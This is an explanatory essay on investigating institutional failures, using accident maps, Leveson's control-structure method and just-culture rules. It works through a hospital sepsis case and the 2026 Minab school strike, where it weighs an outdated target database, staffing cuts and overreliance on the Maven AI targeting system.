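Some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. An all-clear is wrong if the scan is known to show a brain bleed, but people disagree about what a fair ranking of job applicants would be, and some definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied together. An auditor could give recruiters pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and check whether the software or the recruiters treat them differently. That would catch one kind of unfairness, but a recruiter who passed might still be approving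 rankings that are unfair in other ways.

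## Investigating a failure

Even a hospital that passes every audit can harm a patient. The investigation then tends to start with the person who gave the last approval, because their name is on the record and their decision came closest to the harm. It often ends there too. Two methods from safety research help investigators look further.

### Accident maps and control structures

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, set out the basis for accident maps in a 1997 paper on risk management. In his view, people control a hazardous activity at several levels at once, from government and regulators down through the company and its managers to the staff and the physical work. An accident map has a row for each level. The investigator writes the harm at the bottom and the events that led directly to it just above. For each event, the investigator asks what made it possible and draws an arrow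 from the cause to the effect, often across several rows.

For the sepsis patient, the bottom row would contain the fluid on the lungs, with an arrow leading to it from the doctor's order. The nurse's nine patients, the manager's rota and the budget behind it would appear higher up. The missing cardiology notes would form a second branch, running through the IT department and the supplier and joining the first at the bedside.

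The map shows what influenced what, but not what anyone should have done differently. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who thinks high-reliability theorists trust front-line judgement too much, developed a method that addresses both. She treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nobody enforced a rule that should have kept the system safe. A simplified version of her method has five steps.

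1. State the harm and the rule that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure: everyone who could enforce the rule, with instructions running down the diagram and feedback running up. Software can appear in it too.
3. For each of them, find out what they were supposed to do, what they did, and what they believed about the situation.
4. Ask why their actions made sense to them at the time.
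5. Look for missing or broken links between them, and for changes that weakened control over the years.

On the sepsis ward, the rule might be that no patient with heart failure receives a large volume of fluid until someone has weighed the risk. The doctor believed that the patient had an infection and low blood pressure, which was true but incomplete. The committee wrongly believed that the software received every type of record, and nobody had made the IT department responsible for correcting them.

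### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

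The most detailed public official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) says the mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The second missile hit the upper floor, where children had gone after the first.

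That finding means that somebody aimed at the building, possibly without knowing it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with recklessness and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission cited civil society organisations, which thought the most likely explanation was poor verification and outdated intelligence. It could not easily check this from the inside because Washington did not answer three letters, according to Shalev. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House and the State Department rejected the report (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

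The Pentagon carried out its own review but had apparently not released it by early December. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, relayed a Bloomberg report that the review had been almost finished for months. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Without the review, everything below about databases, AI and staffing rests on press accounts, many of them from anonymous officials.

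According to those accounts, the site record was out of date. The school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. Central Command got the coordinates from a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the school still belonged to the compound, according to a preliminary finding that the *New York Times* first reported and Crust News relays.

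According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

The age of the images explains less of this than it seems to. The *New York Times* reported that they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. The analyst saw the change that same year. Someone who examined even these old images closely might therefore have noticed a separate building.

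AI's role is the least certain link. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, contained Anthropic's language model Claude, and The Decoder cites reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. None of this establishes that Maven recommended the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had done so, and the Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly.

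Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian sites. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked for it, but there were fewer of them by then. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of the unpublished review of the strike, which lists staffing cuts among the causes. Erfan describes the office for protecting civilians as "gutted".

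### Who could have stopped it

Leveson's method suits this case because much of the reporting concerns information that did not reach people with authority. The rule was that nobody should attack a site without checking that it was still military. The table lists who could have helped enforce this rule.

| Who had some control | What they could do | What they apparently had to go on | What remains unknown |
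|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst, in 2019 | Report the change | A correct view of the site | Whether anyone said that the note had gone no further |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Correct the record | Old images and several reviews | Why no review led to a correction |
| Maven and the staff using it | Propose and rank targets | Whatever data the Pentagon supplied | Whether Maven proposed this building |
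| Central Command | Order vetting or reject the target | A record that showed a naval base | Whether vetting took place, and what the vetters consulted |
| Civilian-protection staff | Question a target | Fewer colleagues than before | Whether anybody asked them about Minab |
| Pentagon leaders | Pay for better databases, set staffing, make vetting compulsory | A warning from government auditors in 2020 | Who approved the cuts, and on what advice |

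The analyst knew about the change but apparently could not correct the target list, while the commander could remove the building from the list but seems not to have known about the change. An investigator who looked only at the approval would conclude that the commander should have checked more carefully. That may be right, but the next commander would still face the same broken link between the analyst's tool and the database.

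Several people reviewed the building, but extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same faulty record. Similarly, a doctor who sees only the sepsis software's data will miss what the software missed. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, so a reviewer who searched the web might have added more protection than another who checked the database.

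The bottom row covers the longest period. The Decoder describes a target database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry, and a replacement that is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies. From then on, the officials in charge could foresee errors in the database, even if not this one. That puts them in much the same position as the committee that set the sepsis threshold.

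### "Humans, not AI"

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI. A week earlier, The Washington Post (2026) had reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. On this view, accountability lies with those who kept the site record and those who should have verified it.

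There is good support for this account. The record was wrong years before anyone put a language model into Maven. The United States also made a similar mistake without a language model in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because target databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

Bloomberg's sources nevertheless describe a Pentagon review that counts overreliance on AI among the causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the article, in which AI is one cause among several. Relying too much on a tool is something people do, so this account points to whoever gave the software work that had taken analysts hours, and to whoever cut the staff who might have checked the results.

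The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they lead an investigator to different people. An investigator who stops at "humans, not AI" may look only at a database clerk and the officer who approved the target, and that officer could become a moral crumple zone. One who stops at overreliance on AI may overlook the record, which would have misled a careful human planner too. An essay in Lawfare argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department rather than with whether targeting involved AI. That leads to the secretary and his predecessors, who controlled the budgets and the rules.

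An investigator could ask what would have happened without Maven. If planners had put the naval base on a target list years earlier and Maven only matched it to a missile, removing Maven would have changed almost nothing. The decision to rely on Maven would have mattered a great deal if Maven moved the site from a long list of minor targets to the list for the first day, and analysts had stopped examining each site. A decision record with the recommendation, the time it was shown and the approver's reason would show which of these happened.

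Haste on the day is a weak excuse for not checking this target, because the site had been in the database for years and somebody could have examined it weeks before the war. Central Command could hardly have checked all 1,000 suggestions properly that morning, since spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working an eight-hour shift. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

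The remedy for overreliance on AI may include more software. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has moved in this direction by announcing an initiative on AI agents. Such a check could have identified a school that had a website, if someone had time to review the mismatches.

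It is much harder to establish what Central Command itself has changed. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised in May that the findings would be public once the inquiry was complete. Until they are, outsiders cannot easily check whether analysts' notes now reach the target database, whether vetting has become compulsory for fixed sites, or whether anyone has replaced the missing specialists. Those are the changes to look for, because each would repair a link listed in the table, while a new training course for the officers who approve targets would not repair any of them.

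The same method works for false information that someone discovers before it leads to an attack. In September 2026, CNN described a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship. An investigator of such a case would want to know whether the software or a person introduced the error, what other evidence anyone compared the report with, and whether everyone who received it also received the correction.

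### Just culture

An investigation depends on people being willing to describe what they did. An analyst who expects a court martial, or a nurse who expects to lose her licence, has good reason to say very little. A just culture is meant to remove that reason by protecting people from punishment for honest mistakes.

In European aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain safety events. In return, it protects them from punishment for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they reported unless it involved wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must also write its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

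The regulation leaves national criminal law in place. In general, a state should not prosecute an unintended breach that it learned of only through such a report, but a prosecutor who hears about the event another way can still bring charges. Prosecutors usually hear about fatal accidents without a report, so the protection is weakest in the cases where people fear punishment most.

A separate EU regulation protects the records of accident investigations, including witnesses' statements and cockpit voice recordings. Investigators may use them to prevent accidents. Others may obtain them only if the competent authority decides that disclosure would do more good than harm, after considering the effect on future investigations. The prosecution of the two Japanese controllers is an example of what the controllers' federation feared would happen without such protection.

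A hospital has to decide which records to protect in this way. The score, the time of the alert and the doctor's order are part of the patient's care, and the family should be able to see them. The hospital should protect what the nurse later tells an investigator about clearing alerts in batches, because it would never have learned of this without the nurse's help. If managers can use that statement in a disciplinary hearing, the next nurse will not make one. The hospital can protect the statement and still publish its finding that night staff cleared alerts in batches because they had no time to assess each patient. Similarly, the Pentagon could withhold names and classified methods and still explain why the school was on the list.

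### Who draws the line?

People generally agree that a just culture should punish recklessness and forgive honest error. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues that this settles very little, because someone still has to judge which of the two an action was, and an investigator can't discover that as a fact. He therefore thinks an organisation should spend less effort defining the line between them and more deciding who draws it.

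A manager might call the nurse's clearing of alerts in batches a wilful violation, since the nurse knew the protocol required an assessment of every patient. Another nurse would probably call it the only way to get through the night. If the manager who assigned the nurse nine patients also decides whether the nurse was culpable, that manager is judging a case in which the rota may have been a cause. It would be fairer to give the decision to a small panel that includes a nurse from another ward and somebody from outside the hospital, to choose its members before anything goes wrong, and to allow an appeal.

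Dekker would also ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need, whereas a disciplinary hearing usually establishes which rule someone broke and what penalty they deserve. The patient's family may need an explanation and money for care at home. The doctor may need help to go on working. The hospital owes the family an honest account under either approach, but under Dekker's the people involved may have to give it in person. That can be harder than accepting a reprimand, and it fits Bovens's idea of accountability, provided that a forum can still impose consequences.

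### Learning and punishment

The argument for restraint in punishing people is that they report fewer problems when they fear blame. Suppose 20 nurses each notice that the cardiology notes are missing. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that the hospital hears from at least one is 88%. If fear of blame cuts each nurse's chance to 1%, the hospital's chance falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an organisation could lose most of its warnings after a few unfair punishments.

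The Minab case shows a limit of this argument. The analyst did report the change, and as far as anyone has said, fear had nothing to do with what followed. The note went into a tool that the target planners did not use, and protecting front-line staff would not have got the note to the planners. Someone with a budget had to connect that tool to the planners' system, and ending the punishment of staff does not in itself give leaders a reason to spend the money.

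The most common complaint about system explanations is that they excuse the people at the top. If an accident had a dozen causes going back years, no leader seems to have caused much of it. The complaint has some support here, because a complicated explanation can give an institution a reason to wait. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported an official's explanation that Central Command had received the findings in April and delayed them because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In June, according to Crust News, President Trump said of the strike, "Mistakes are made," and an explanation that vague can leave out everyone who made a decision.

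Neither is a fault in the methods when investigators use them properly. Accident maps and control structures have rows for leaders, and investigators should fill them with particular decisions, such as leaving vetting optional, cutting a team, or postponing a database after auditors had warned about it. Leaders usually meet the conditions of control and knowledge better than the operator does, because they have months to decide and can ask for advice. An investigator should apply the same test to them as to a nurse or a controller, and ask whether a competent person in that post would have done the same. On vetting, a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. If the commander did skip it, that will be hard to describe as an ordinary lapse.

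Just culture would not automatically protect such a commander either, because it excludes recklessness, the word the UN mission used about the strike. However, the mission's finding concerns the United States as a whole, and holding a particular officer or official responsible would require evidence of what that person knew. That evidence is presumably in the unpublished review and the files behind it.

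Punishment serves purposes that learning cannot. It shows the bereaved that the wrong done to them was serious, and it may deter leaders who would accept a study of "systemic factors" but fear losing their careers. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission asked for full compensation and for independent investigations that hold those responsible to account. But punishing only the officer who approved the target would leave an unreliable database in use and might lead other officers to say less next time.

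Aviation handles the conflict with separate inquiries. Safety investigators look for causes and do not apportion blame, while prosecutors and employers gather their own evidence. A hospital or an army can copy this, but the arrangement protects the public only if the safety findings are published and somebody independent conducts the other inquiry. In the Minab case, the department whose decisions are in question ordered the review, holds the evidence and chooses the date of publication. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March, and two senators wrote again in July. On Bovens's definition, Hegseth will not have accounted for the strike until a forum such as Congress has the findings and can question him and act on his answers.
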